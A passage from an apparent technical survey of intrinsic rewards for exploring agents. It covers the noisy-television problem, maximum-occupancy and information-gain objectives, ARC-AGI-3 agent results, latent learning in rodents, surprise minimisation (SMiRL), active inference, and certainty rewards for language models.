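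More practice does not remove the reward for random outcomes. If the reward is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent's model gave to what actually happened, then an agent with a perfect model still receives an average reward equal to the entropy of the outcome. With ten equally likely channels, that is $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, per press, however long the agent trains, while the reward for everything predictable in the maze eventually falls to zero.

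Burda and colleagues built a nine-room maze and started the agent in the room farthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. Agents that received only a reward of +1 at the goal never found it. Agents that were also rewarded for prediction error usually learned to reach it every time. The prediction-error reward led them to the goal the first time, and the +1 then reinforced returning to it.

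The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. These agents had a task reward, which gave them an incentive to leave the television that an agent driven by curiosity alone would have lacked.

A count bonus is less vulnerable if the television has only a few channels, because the agent eventually sees each one many times. But if the screen shows static, no picture repeats exactly, so every one counts as new.

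### Remedies and their costs

Learned features should help when the noise is outside the agent's control, because the noise doesn't help the model guess actions. They did not solve the problem in the nine-room maze, where the agent itself changed the channel. They can also leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect, such as a gate that opens on a timer.

RND removes chance from the prediction problem, since the same picture always has the same correct answer. New pictures are still new to it, though. *Prioritized Generative Replay* (2024) compared agents in two versions of a set of randomised mazes with a noisy television. Each agent received the task reward, and all but one also received a curiosity bonus. These are their average task rewards after 10 million steps:

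| Bonus | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Prediction error | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| RND | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| Episodic curiosity | 16.3 | 12.9 |

Prediction error did worse than no bonus at all, and RND made almost no difference.

Episodic curiosity, Savinov and colleagues' remedy, did much better. The agent keeps a memory of its observations during the current run. A separate network estimates how many steps separate those observations from the present one, and the agent earns a bonus only if the number exceeds a threshold. The agent can reach a new channel with one button press, so it earns no bonus for changing channels. The drawbacks are an extra network to train, a memory to search at every step, and a threshold that the designer has to choose.

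This bonus would behave differently from a count in the example maze. If the corridor is four moves long and the bonus requires a distance of more than four steps, only the exit earns a bonus, because it is five steps from the junction and no cell of the room is more than three steps away. The agent empties its memory before each run, so the exit earns the same bonus every time and the agent always goes there. In variant A, this meets the standard of reliably going to the exit and stopping. It works because the exit is farther away than anything else, but with a corridor of three moves the exit would earn nothing.

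Another remedy rewards the agent for how much its prediction error has fallen since the last update, rather than for the error itself. This reward can be negative (*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, 2026). Static on a screen never becomes more predictable, so on average the agent gets no reward for watching it. Burda and colleagues object that such measures take a lot of computation and are hard to scale up. A related method trains several models and rewards the agent where their predictions disagree, but each extra model adds computation.

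### A noisy room under MOP

Noise can also attract a MOP agent with a positive state weight $\beta$, and that attraction never fades. Its strength depends on $\beta$ and the discount factor $\gamma$. A version of the example maze with a noisy room in place of the exit illustrates this. The noisy room offers four moves, like the ordinary room, but each move sends the agent to one of four cells at random.

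With $\alpha=1$, each step is worth $\ln 4$ in the ordinary room and $(1+\beta)\ln 4$ in the noisy one. After discounting for a corridor of $d$ moves, the agent prefers the noisy room when

$$\gamma^d\,(1+\beta)>1.$$

For a corridor of five moves, the policy formula gives the following probabilities of going to the noisy room:

| State weight $\beta$ | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
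| 0 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | Above 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.91 | Above 0.999 |

With $\beta=0$, noise gives no reward and taking the corridor only loses reward. The preference changes at $\beta=0.69$ when $\gamma$ is 0.9, but at only 0.05 when $\gamma$ is 0.99, because the agent then discounts rewards at the end of the walk very little. If the only noisy place in a maze were its exit, a designer could use a positive $\beta$ to send the agent there.

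### Games with no stated rules or goal

Since 2025, a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3 has tested whether agents can find an endpoint that nobody has described to them. The games use a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, explains that the agent must work out both the rules and the winning condition by playing. Apart from some easy opening levels, the designers aimed for levels that a random player would solve less than once in 10,000 attempts. The games should suit an agent that seeks novelty, because a level ends as soon as the agent meets the winning condition, so it never has to choose to stay at the endpoint.

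Search did well at first. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports the results of a competition on three hidden games, in which the score measured how few actions an agent needed compared with people:

| Agent | Method | Levels completed | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Learns which actions change the screen | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Builds a graph of screens and prunes useless actions | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
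| Explore It Till You Solve It | Searches a graph of screens | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |

StochasticGoose closely resembles the novelty seekers, but it favours actions that change something, whether or not the result is new. The language model completed far fewer levels but used so few actions that it had the second-highest score in this table.

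The third agent, from *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025), stores every screen it has seen and every action it has tried there. If the current screen has an untried action, the agent tries it. Otherwise, it takes the shortest known route to a screen that has one. In games with mouse clicks, it first tries shapes that look like buttons. This amounts to a count bonus that rewards an action only the first time the agent tries it on a given screen.

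A bug sometimes trapped the agent in a loop during the competition. In later runs without the bug, the agent completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels in six games. Rudakov and colleagues also compared methods on the three hidden games, allowing each method 4,000 actions per game. Their agent completed ten levels, compared with six for a random player and five for the language model.

The method requires that the same action on the same screen always have the same result, and that the screen show everything that matters. A lamp that flickered at random would fill the graph with new screens. The researchers also warn that the most interesting states in an unfamiliar game may have nothing to do with its goal, so curiosity may not lead to progress.

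When the full benchmark appeared in March 2026, its scoring gave almost no credit for exhaustive search. An agent's score on a level is now the square of the ratio of human actions to its own, with a cap for very fast solutions. An agent that needs ten times as many actions as a person scores 1 per cent. The best language model at first scored 0.5 per cent.

Some researchers doubted that the public games tested exploration at all. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) argues that non-intelligent strategies can get through all 25. This criticism does not apply to the hidden games, which determine the official scores and which the designers made harder and deliberately different.

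Language models improved very quickly on the hidden games. The best official result in mid-July was 7.78 per cent, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Later that month, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2 per cent. The autumn results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December results from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

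| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Provider's own setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The provider's setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning. This change had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With its provider's setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected even successful machines to need much more exploration than people. It found that this is still true of brute-force search but not of the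 best language models.

Tufa Labs, which built StochasticGoose, also switched to a language model. ARC Prize describes the lab's 2026 entry as a small model that plays by writing and running code, and it won that year's competition with 72.56 per cent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. This entry has no learned exploration policy; it tries a few actions to test a guess about the rules, then records which rules it has confirmed or ruled out.

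GPT-6 Astra's approach to a maze-like game with guards shows how this differs from seeking novelty. When it had access to a programming environment, it first wrote a program to find routes. It then added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. It used wrong predictions to correct its model of the game rather than seeking them out.

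These agents still get information about the endpoint from the instructions and the games themselves. The official instructions tell the model that it is playing a game and should try to win. Completing a level confirms a guess about the winning condition, and the easy first level shows how the game works. The designers also build every game from ideas that people find natural, such as objects, symmetry and containment. A language model can combine these clues with prior knowledge of human-made puzzles to guess where the goal is, whereas a method that only counts past visits cannot use them. If a designer hid the winning condition in an arbitrary, unmarked cell, the language model would have to search for it too.

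## Gaining information about the environment

Information gain avoids the lure of the noisy television by rewarding changes in the agent's beliefs instead of surprise. The agent starts with a set of possible worlds, each a complete account of how the environment might respond to its actions, and gives each one a probability. If an observation $o$ changes the probability of world $w$ from $p(w)$ to $p(w\mid o)$, the information gain is

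$$\sum_w p(w\mid o)\,\log_2\frac{p(w\mid o)}{p(w)}.$$

Averaged over the observations the agent expects, this is the mutual information between the world and the observation.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. The first toss has an expected surprise of 0.81 bits, but only 0.31 bits of that are information about the coin. The remaining 0.5 bits come from the possibility that the coin is fair, in which case nobody could predict the toss. If it lands tails, the coin must be fair, and every later toss gives the agent 1 bit of surprise but no information about the coin.

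In the example maze, suppose the agent knows everything except what lies at the end of the corridor, and considers variants A and B equally likely. It can learn nothing from the room and one bit from the exit, which is discounted to $\gamma^d$ bits at the junction. An agent that maximises information gain therefore takes the exit door on its first run, however long the corridor is. With the same beliefs, $\gamma=0.9$ and a corridor of five moves, a maximum occupancy principle (MOP) agent that values only action entropy would take that door about 0.1 per cent of the time. On the second run, the information-maximising agent has nothing left to learn, so it has no preference between the doors. If it had been uncertain about the room instead, it would have gone there first.

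### An alarm that may never ring

The coin example shows that surprise and information can differ, but it doesn't show whether an agent that maximises some other intrinsic reward will miss information it could have had. Viteri and colleagues tested this with a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent switches the machine on, it must permanently choose one of two modes. In inspection mode, the display shows whether the alarm will ever ring and then goes blank. In play mode, the display stays on and shows a digit that depends on which button the agent presses, in a colour chosen by a fair coin toss. The agent already knows these display rules, so it learns nothing about them by playing. It can hear the alarm in either mode.

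To compare two policies, Viteri and colleagues ask whether the record of actions and observations from one could be used to fake the record of the other. The faker can use random numbers but isn't told which world is real. If $E$ is the experiment that produced the available record and $T$ is the one to be faked, the error is

$$\delta(E,T)=\inf_G\;\sup_w\; d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(GE(w),\,T(w)\big).$$

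Here $G$ is a method of faking records, and $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between any event's probability under the fake records and its probability under the genuine ones. The formula gives the smallest worst-case distance, across all worlds, that any method can achieve. One policy explores at least as well as another if, given enough time to collect data, it can reproduce every finite record of the other to any desired accuracy.

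An agent that inspects can reproduce what a player would have seen. It copies the alarm readings from its own record and generates the display from the known rules. A player cannot do the reverse, and the proof takes only a few steps:

1. Stop the player at any time and compare two worlds, one where the alarm never rings and one where it rings later than that.
2. The player's records have the same distribution in both worlds, so any method of faking the inspection result must answer "it will ring" with the same probability $q$ in both.
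3. That answer is wrong with probability $q$ in the first world and right with probability $q$ in the second, so the errors are at least $q$ and $1-q$.
4. One of these must be at least one half.

Waiting longer doesn't help, because the alarm could always ring later. An agent that inspects with probability $s$ has an error of exactly $(1-s)/2$.

This is a demanding standard. In Viteri and colleagues' example, the alarm has a one-half probability of never ringing, a one-quarter probability of ringing at the first opportunity, one-eighth at the second, and so on. After ten silent opportunities, a player would estimate the chance of a later alarm at about 0.1 per cent. Most people would say the player had more or less learned the answer, but the error stays at one half because the criterion measures error in the worst world, however improbable that world is.

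The agent faces a similar choice at the one-way doors of the example maze. If it doesn't know whether the exit is variant A or B, it can find out with a run through the exit door. It can also simulate a run in the room, because it already knows the room. After an actual run in the room, it would still have an error of one half about the exit.

### What the other objectives lead to

Viteri and colleagues worked out exactly what an agent would do if it fully maximised each objective. They used the alarm for some objectives and small purpose-built environments for others, so the errors below are not a ranking of the objectives.

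| Objective | Environment | Optimal behaviour | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise at observations | Alarm | Skips inspection | 1/2 |
| Count bonus over 64 or more steps | Alarm | Skips inspection | 1/2 |
| Empowerment | Alarm | Skips inspection | 1/2 |
| MOP | Five states | Reads the unknown bit with probability 1/3 | 1/3 |
| State-visitation entropy | Three states | Never reads the bit | 1/2 |
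| DIAYN (skill discovery) | Five states | Reads the bit with probability at most 1/2 | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| Discounted information gain | Alarm | Inspects | 0 |

The surprise seeker gets 2 bits of surprise from switching on the machine in either mode. Each later reading adds another bit if the display is active and none if it is blank. An active display also gives an empowered agent one bit of control, because the agent can choose the digit. An agent with a count bonus also does better by playing, since it sees almost nothing but zeros when it inspects. None of these agents does worse on its own objective by skipping the inspection.

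The MOP result follows from the softmax policy. The agent starts with a choice of two actions. One reveals an unknown bit by moving the agent to a state that depends on it, and the other moves the agent at random to one of two uninformative states. All four states are absorbing, so only the first step counts. With equal weights on action and state entropy, the value of the random action is $\ln 2$ higher than that of the revealing action, so the agent takes it twice as often. With no weight on state entropy, the agent would take each action half the time, giving an error of one quarter.

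In the example for state-visitation entropy, the agent can test an unknown bit or move at random, and either choice puts it permanently in one of two states. In any given world, testing always leads to the same state, whereas moving at random leads to each state equally often across runs. The random move therefore scores higher under the objective, although it reveals nothing about the bit. DIAYN fails similarly, because an agent can make its skills perfectly distinguishable by going to two labelled states without learning which world it is in.

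Even some rewards for changing beliefs can favour less informative actions. Suppose there are sixteen equally likely worlds, described by four bits. One action reveals all four bits at once, and another reveals three of them one at a time but never the fourth. These are the total rewards without discounting:

| Reward for a change in beliefs | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---|---|
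| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Sum of squared changes (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 1.88 | 3 |
| Squared changes in square roots (Hellinger) | 1.5 | 1.76 |

The last two measures reward the total distance the beliefs move, so several small changes can produce a larger reward than one big change. The first two depend, on average, only on where the beliefs start and end. The absolute and Hellinger measures did lead the agent to inspect the alarm, so a reward can succeed in one environment and fail in another.

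Compression progress, which rewards a learner for finding shorter descriptions of its stored observations, can also fail. Suppose one button reveals an unknown bit, another gives a random bit, and every later observation repeats the first observation. The learner isn't told which button is which, and its records look alike whichever one it presses. Viteri and colleagues prove that in at least one of the two possible assignments of the buttons, some policy that presses the random button achieves the highest possible score. This might change if the learner were told what each button does.

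### When maximising information works

When there are finitely many possible worlds, each with some initial probability, a policy that explores strictly better than another by this criterion always has a higher total undiscounted information gain. The same is true of the Brier reward and of the total gain in any continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs. If some policy can reproduce the records of every other policy, only policies that can do so achieve the maximum.

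The guarantee requires a positive minimum probability for every world because information gain is an average over worlds, while the criterion depends on the worst one. If every world has a probability of at least 5 per cent, an average error of 0.1 per cent allows an error of at most 2 per cent in any single world. The alarm example has infinitely many worlds, so their probabilities have no such minimum. Over an unlimited run without discounting, every policy in that example gains the same 2 bits, including one that never inspects. With any discount factor below one, or any finite horizon, an information seeker inspects because inspecting gives it the answer sooner.

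The guarantee also holds for some infinite sets of worlds, provided that every sequence of worlds in the set has a subsequence that converges to a world in the set. Each world must still have a nonzero initial probability, and the total uncertainty must be finite. The alarm example fails the convergence condition because worlds with later and later alarms converge to one where the machine reports "it will ring" but never rings, and that world is not in the set.

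For any set of worlds, Viteri and colleagues construct a score that is always higher for better exploration. They list enough experiments to approximate every possible one, give each a positive weight, and subtract the weighted errors from 1. However, no algorithm can calculate such a score to any desired accuracy for every policy. For example, a policy could run a computer program in the background and read an unknown bit only if the program stops. If the program stops, this policy explores as well as one that reads the bit immediately; otherwise, it explores as badly as one that never reads it. An algorithm that calculated the score could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

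A perfect score may also be impossible. If the agent can read only one of two unknown bits, the more often it reads the first, the larger its error about the second. The score can select a compromise, but which one depends on the weights.

### Short-term planning

Viteri and colleagues also computed the best short-term policies for 22 sets of four or eight worlds, with the rules of each world supplied. One policy directly minimised the average error in reproducing 128 possible three-step experiments. On the hardest of 32,768 four-step experiments, this policy had a lower error than the Brier policy in 18 sets, the same error in two and a higher error in two. But compared with a policy that minimised the largest error while collecting at least as much Brier reward, it had a lower error in only six sets and a higher error in 15.

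Another test checked whether the policies could reproduce the records of six fixed three-step policies, each to within 2 per cent. The table shows the number of sets, out of 22, in which they reproduced all six.

| What the policy optimised | After four steps | After five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Largest reproduction error | 4 | 16 |
| Average reproduction error | 4 | 14 |
| Brier reward | 6 | 10 |
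| Information gain | 5 | 8 |
| Count bonus | 3 | 5 |
| Nothing (random actions) | 1 | 4 |

The direct methods did best with five steps but not with four. The researchers designed these comparisons after looking at the cases, and an earlier version of the direct approach had done worse than the Brier policy in five of ten sets and matched it in the other five. The study therefore doesn't show that minimising reproduction error is generally better than maximising information.

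The exact results for the other objectives also assume an agent that has already found the best policy for its reward and gets one chance to choose, so we can infer little from them about what an agent learns during training. An agent still learning to maximise surprise may inspect the alarm on many practice runs, and a designer who keeps records of those runs will have the answer even if the final policy always plays. In a maze that the agent can enter repeatedly, choosing a wrong door wastes one run instead of closing off the information forever.

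### Six signals compared in simulation

*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compared six intrinsic rewards in agents that started without a map. The environments had 100 states arranged as rooms and corridors. Some had a "sink" room that was easy to fall into from elsewhere, a "source" room with direct routes to many other places, or a room where moves had random results.

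Each agent estimated where its actions led by counting:

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{C_{s,a,s'}+1/N}{C_{s,a}+1},$$

where $N$ is the number of states, $C_{s,a}$ is the number of times the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$, and $C_{s,a,s'}$ is how often this led to $s'$. Surprise was $-\ln\hat P$. Information gain was the KL divergence of the updated estimate from the old one, a practical substitute for the change in beliefs over whole worlds.

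For a move that always has the same result, this formula gives a surprise of 4.61 nats on the first try, 0.68 on the second and 0.40 on the third. The information gain on the same three tries is 0.65, 0.06 and 0.02. For a move that leads at random to one of four cells, surprise settles at 1.39 per try, while information gain still falls to zero.

Across 135 types of environment, information gain was generally the best reward for discovering new states and building an accurate map, while a novelty reward was best for visiting all states evenly. Agents that maximised surprise also discovered states quickly and built accurate maps, although they later spent much of their time in the random room. This supports the distinction between an agent's final policy and its training data. While an agent is still learning, an unfamiliar action is both surprising and informative. Along random walks, surprise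 and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87.

Empowerment did badly because the agents had to estimate it from an incomplete map. If an agent has tried none of the actions in a state, the formula predicts the same distribution of outcomes for each action, which implies that the agent has no control there. These agents stayed in familiar places. When Gruaz and colleagues gave them the true map, the agents spent most of their time in the source room.

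The researchers then placed a reward at a randomly chosen state, in three different ways:

| When the reward appears | What the agent has to do | Best single signal |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Find it for the first time | Information gain |
| After 2,000 steps, with its location announced | Go there using its map | Information gain |
| After 2,000 steps, unannounced | Come across it while exploring | Novelty |

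The first test resembles passing through a maze exit, and the second resembles reaching an exit on request. Neither measures whether an agent would stop at the exit without an external reward. Information gain cannot make the agent stop there, because the reward it provides fades everywhere and the agent ends up moving at random. For the same reason, novelty did better in the third test, where the agent had to keep patrolling a maze it already knew. A reward of three parts information gain and one part novelty came close to the best result in all three tests.

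The ranking depended on the shape of the environment. In one set of tests with a sink room, a novelty reward was among the best for discovering states when the other states formed a line, but among the worst when they branched like a tree. An agent drawn to new states may follow one branch and never try the others. Gruaz and colleagues also gave every agent perfect memory and tuned the randomness of its choices separately for each reward, measure and type of environment, which are advantages an animal or robot in an unfamiliar maze doesn't have.

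### Latent learning

The test with an announced reward resembles a classic 1930 experiment in which Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day, a second never did, and a third found it only from day 11. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* shows their running times over 22 days. Macmillan's *Latent Learning* reports that the third group's errors fell sharply on day 12. After a single rewarded trial, these rats did as well as those fed from the start, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*.

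Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout during the unrewarded days but had no reason to use it. Psychologists call this latent learning. In the terms used for artificial agents, the rats built a map by exploring. They learned which place on it mattered only when they came across the food on day 11, whereas the simulated agents received the location directly.

The rats without food may have had another reason to reach the end. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that in most maze studies, the experimenter picks the animal up once it reaches the target box. If a rat prefers its home cage to the maze, being picked up could act as a small reward. This might explain some learning before day 11, but not the sudden improvement after the food appeared.

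Rosenberg and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving their mice alone in the labyrinth all night. In about ten drinks, the thirsty mice learned a route that amounts to 9.5 bits of choices. In at least half of these mice, some of the learning was sudden. One mouse found the water after 75 seconds. At 2,070 seconds, it abruptly began taking long, direct routes there from distant parts of the maze about five times as often as before.

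The mice did not depend on scent trails or other marks in the maze. After four mice had learned the route, the researchers rotated the maze by 180 degrees, so any such marks led to the wrong place. Three of the four went to the correct location on their first entry, and the fourth made one wrong visit before finding it.

This experiment cannot show how much the mice had learned before their first drink, because water was available from the beginning. The mice that got no water in the maze may have built a map too, but Rosenberg and colleagues never tested this by giving them a destination. A direct test would be to turn on the water for these mice late in the night and compare how many drinks they needed with how many mice new to the maze needed.

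Newer work suggests that they would need fewer. In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) put mice in a rearrangeable three-dimensional labyrinth. The mice learned a complex route within a few rewards, and a computational model indicated that much of the learning happened before the first reward. Mice without a neocortex or hippocampus could also learn the route, but they took longer, mainly because they explored less efficiently. The quality of exploration can therefore matter a lot even when the ability to learn is intact.

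Information gain alone doesn't explain why the mice kept exploring. An agent driven only by information would lose interest in a maze that never changed, but Rosenberg and colleagues found that the mice without water spent 44 per cent of the night in theirs. Mice were also most likely to re-enter the maze just after leaving it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if exploring satisfied their curiosity. Their exploration did become about 23 per cent less efficient as the night went on, which is consistent with an information seeker drifting towards random movement. But simple turning habits, such as alternating left and right, account for about 87 per cent of their efficiency, so the mice may not have been calculating the value of information. They may also have expected the maze to change, which would give them a reason to keep patrolling it.

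Mice also learn routes that become useful only in an emergency. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* reports that mice learned the shortest way to a shelter while exploring freely, before they had experienced any threat. They had to learn the layout of the arena, but their preference for short escape routes was innate.

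## Minimising surprise or uncertainty

Most of the criteria so far reward an agent for variety, control or new knowledge. Some researchers do the opposite and reward the agent for keeping its experience predictable. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) argue that the right choice depends on the environment. In a maze or a typical video game, little happens until the agent acts, so it needs skill to find variety but not to maintain order. In a world of falling objects, storms and predators, conditions change whatever the agent does, so maintaining order takes skill.

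One study compared the entropy of the states seen by an order-seeking agent and a novelty-seeking agent with that of a random agent. In a Doom scenario where enemies throw fireballs, the order seeker lowered entropy by 43.1 relative to the random agent, while the novelty seeker left it almost unchanged. In Berzerk, an Atari game set in mazes, the order seeker lowered it by only 2.9 and the novelty seeker raised it by 17.2.

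### Surprise-minimising reinforcement learning

Berseth and colleagues' method, SMiRL, fits a probability model $p_\theta$ to the states the agent has seen so far in the current run. The reward for each new state is its log probability under that model:

$$r(s_t)=\ln p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t).$$

A familiar state has a high probability under the model, so it gets a higher reward than an unfamiliar one. On average, maximising the total reward lowers an upper bound on the summed entropy of the states the agent visits. The same state can be familiar in one run and unfamiliar in another, so the policy also receives the model's parameters and the number of steps so far.

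The agent can earn reward by returning to familiar states or by changing its situation so that later states become familiar. In *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* (2020), Berseth gives the example of an agent exposed to changing weather. Building a shelter is unfamiliar at first, but conditions inside it are steady.

In Tetris, the agent played almost perfectly after 3,000 rounds of training and never filled the board. It did as well as an agent trained with a penalty for losing. Clearing rows keeps the board looking much the same, whereas a neglected board passes through many configurations. Agents that sought novelty built increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores fell.

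SMiRL also learned to dodge fireballs in two Doom scenarios. A simulated humanoid trained with SMiRL braced itself at the edge of a cliff and stayed on a pedestal while objects flew at it. Novelty-seeking agents jumped off both because there are many ways to fall. These tests date from 2019 and 2020. Berseth and colleagues chose the environments because they were unstable.

HauntedHouse is the closest of these environments to a maze with an exit. Enemies chase the agent down hallways, and doors in random positions lead to a safe room that the enemies cannot enter. SMiRL alone did not explore enough to reach the safe room. When the researchers added a count bonus, the agent learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early in the run in exchange for much less later. The safe room attracts this agent because the designer made it calm by keeping the enemies out.

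### Sitting still in the example maze

A maze without enemies has a trivial solution. Suppose the agent has a map of variant A with a corridor of five moves, which makes 16 cells in all. Its model gives each cell the probability $(n+1)/(t+16)$, where $n$ is the number of times it has been there in this run and $t$ is the number of positions it has recorded. Over a run of 49 moves, the total surprise is:

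| Behaviour | Total surprise (nats) |
|---|---|
| Enter the room and keep pushing against a wall | 38.0 |
| Go to the exit and stay there | 53.4 |
| Enter a room where wind blows the agent to a random cell at every step | About 125 |

In the quiet maze, the agent goes to the nearest place where it can stand still. Reaching such a place takes two moves within the room, compared with six through the exit door. The agent has the same preference in variant B, because the field also lets it stand still.

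If the room is windy, the agent goes to the exit and stops. It does this even in variant B, where agents that maximise path entropy, empowerment or novelty would walk on into the field. A surprise minimiser can therefore meet the standard of reliably going to the exit and staying, provided the exit is the first calm place it can reach.

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, tested both minimising and maximising surprise in mazes of 10 by 10 and 32 by 32 cells. The surprise minimiser stood still. The surprise maximiser consistently found the goal, and they report that even an agent trained on a reward of +1 for reaching the goal did not do so consistently. This shows only that the maximiser reaches the goal during a run, since neither surprise nor the task score required it to stay there.

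In a second environment, the agent could catch butterflies that flew about at random. The minimiser caught them, because a caught butterfly no longer moves, and the maximiser avoided them.

### Letting the agent choose the sign

Hugessen and colleagues also built an agent that chooses between the two signs. Before each run, it picks one, favouring whichever has so far made the larger difference to

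$$f=\left|\frac{H_{\text{agent}}-H_{\text{random}}}{H_{\text{random}}}\right|.$$

Here $H_{\text{agent}}$ is the entropy of the states the agent saw during a run, and $H_{\text{random}}$ is the same quantity for a random agent. The reasoning is that an agent must be controlling something if its entropy is far above or below the random agent's.

This agent learned to maximise surprise in the maze and to minimise it in Tetris. With few butterflies on a large map, it learned to catch them. When butterflies were plentiful, a random agent already bumped into most of them, so the adaptive agent learned to avoid them because that made a bigger difference. In simplified versions of Space Invaders and Seaquest, good players and random players saw states with similar entropy, so neither maximising nor minimising surprise helped much. The method detects whether the agent has more effect when it raises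 surprise or lowers it, but only a task score can show whether the designer wanted that behaviour.

SMiRL can also aim at a particular state. Berseth and colleagues filled its model in advance with pictures of Tetris boards they wanted, such as a checkerboard, and the agent arranged blocks to match. Filling the model with pictures of a maze exit would make the exit the most familiar place in the maze, even before the agent had been there.

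### Expected free energy

Active inference builds such a preference into its objective. In the version that Kiefer describes, the agent favours plans with a low expected free energy:

$$G(\pi)=\sum_t\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln P(o_t)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(s_t\mid o_t,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s_t\mid\pi)\big)\big]\Big).$$

$P(o)$ is the preference distribution, which gives high probability to the observations the agent is built to seek. The first term is the surprise the agent expects, measured against its preferences instead of its past experience. $Q(s_t\mid\pi)$ is the agent's belief about the state plan $\pi$ will lead to, and $Q(s_t\mid o_t,\pi)$ is that belief after an observation. The second term is the information the agent gains about its state from the observation, and it is the only term left when the agent has no preferences.

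Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues analysed the case where the agent always knows its state. The objective then compares the states an action leads to with a preference distribution $q$ over states:

$$G_\pi(s)=\sum_{a,s'}\pi(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\left[\ln\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{q(s')}+\gamma\,G_\pi(s')\right].$$

In a deterministic world, the state that follows has $p=1$ and $\ln p=0$, so each step costs $-\ln q(s')$. Minimising $G$ is then the same as maximising the discounted sum of a reward

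$$r(s')=\ln q(s').$$

This reward depends on neither the agent's policy nor what it has learned, so it is extrinsic.

If $q$ is equal for all living states and very small for absorbing ones, the reward is constant while the agent is alive and much lower after it dies. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the agent is then identical to one that receives 1 for each step alive and 0 afterwards. They also prove that its best policy is deterministic apart from ties, because $G$ does not reward varied actions. This differs from the maximum occupancy principle (MOP), and it fits the active inference agent's repetitive behaviour in the grid with two uncertain food sources.

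The same formula solves the example maze if the designer sets $q$ to favour the exit. In variant A with a corridor of five moves, let $q$ be 0.85 at the exit and 0.01 in each of the other 15 cells. A step onto the exit then has a surprise of 0.16, and any other step has a surprise of 4.61. At $\gamma=0.9$, the total discounted surprise is 46.1 for the room door and 19.8 for the exit door, so the agent leaves. With a similar $q$ in variant B, the agent would also leave, and would then stay on the exit cell because every other cell has a higher surprise.

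The preference need not be strong. In the four rooms with food, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave the food location a slightly higher $q$ than everywhere else, and the agent settled there. A slight preference for the exit would work just as well in the example maze, because a corridor cell carries no greater penalty than a room cell.

The agent finds the exit because the designer wrote its location into $q$. If the peak were on a corner of the room, the agent would go there and stay. If $q$ gave every cell equal preference, the agent would have no reason to choose either door under variant B.

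Kiefer acknowledges that in computer models the preference distribution works much like a hand-made reward, but argues that this is not essential to the theory. In some versions the agent has no separate preferences. It uses the same model to predict the world and to represent what normally happens to it, and acts to make that happen. An animal could acquire such a model through evolution, but an artificial agent would still need some source for the expectation that it normally ends up at the exit.

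The equivalence with reward also fails when the agent cannot see its whole situation. Suppose an agent prefers to see an exit sign but doesn't know which passage leads to it. The information term gives it a reason to look around, which a reward of $\ln q$ alone would not provide.

### Language models rewarded for certainty

A language model solving a maths problem also has a goal, the correct answer. It writes its solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. Developers often train such models with verified rewards, where a program checks the final answer against a reference. This requires a reference answer for every problem, so several groups in 2025 tried rewarding the model for certainty instead.

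One such reward is negative token entropy. For a problem $x$ and a solution $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, it is

$$r(x,y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. This is MOP's action entropy with the sign reversed, averaged over the solution. Another is self-certainty, the average distance of the model's predictions from a uniform distribution $U$ over its vocabulary:

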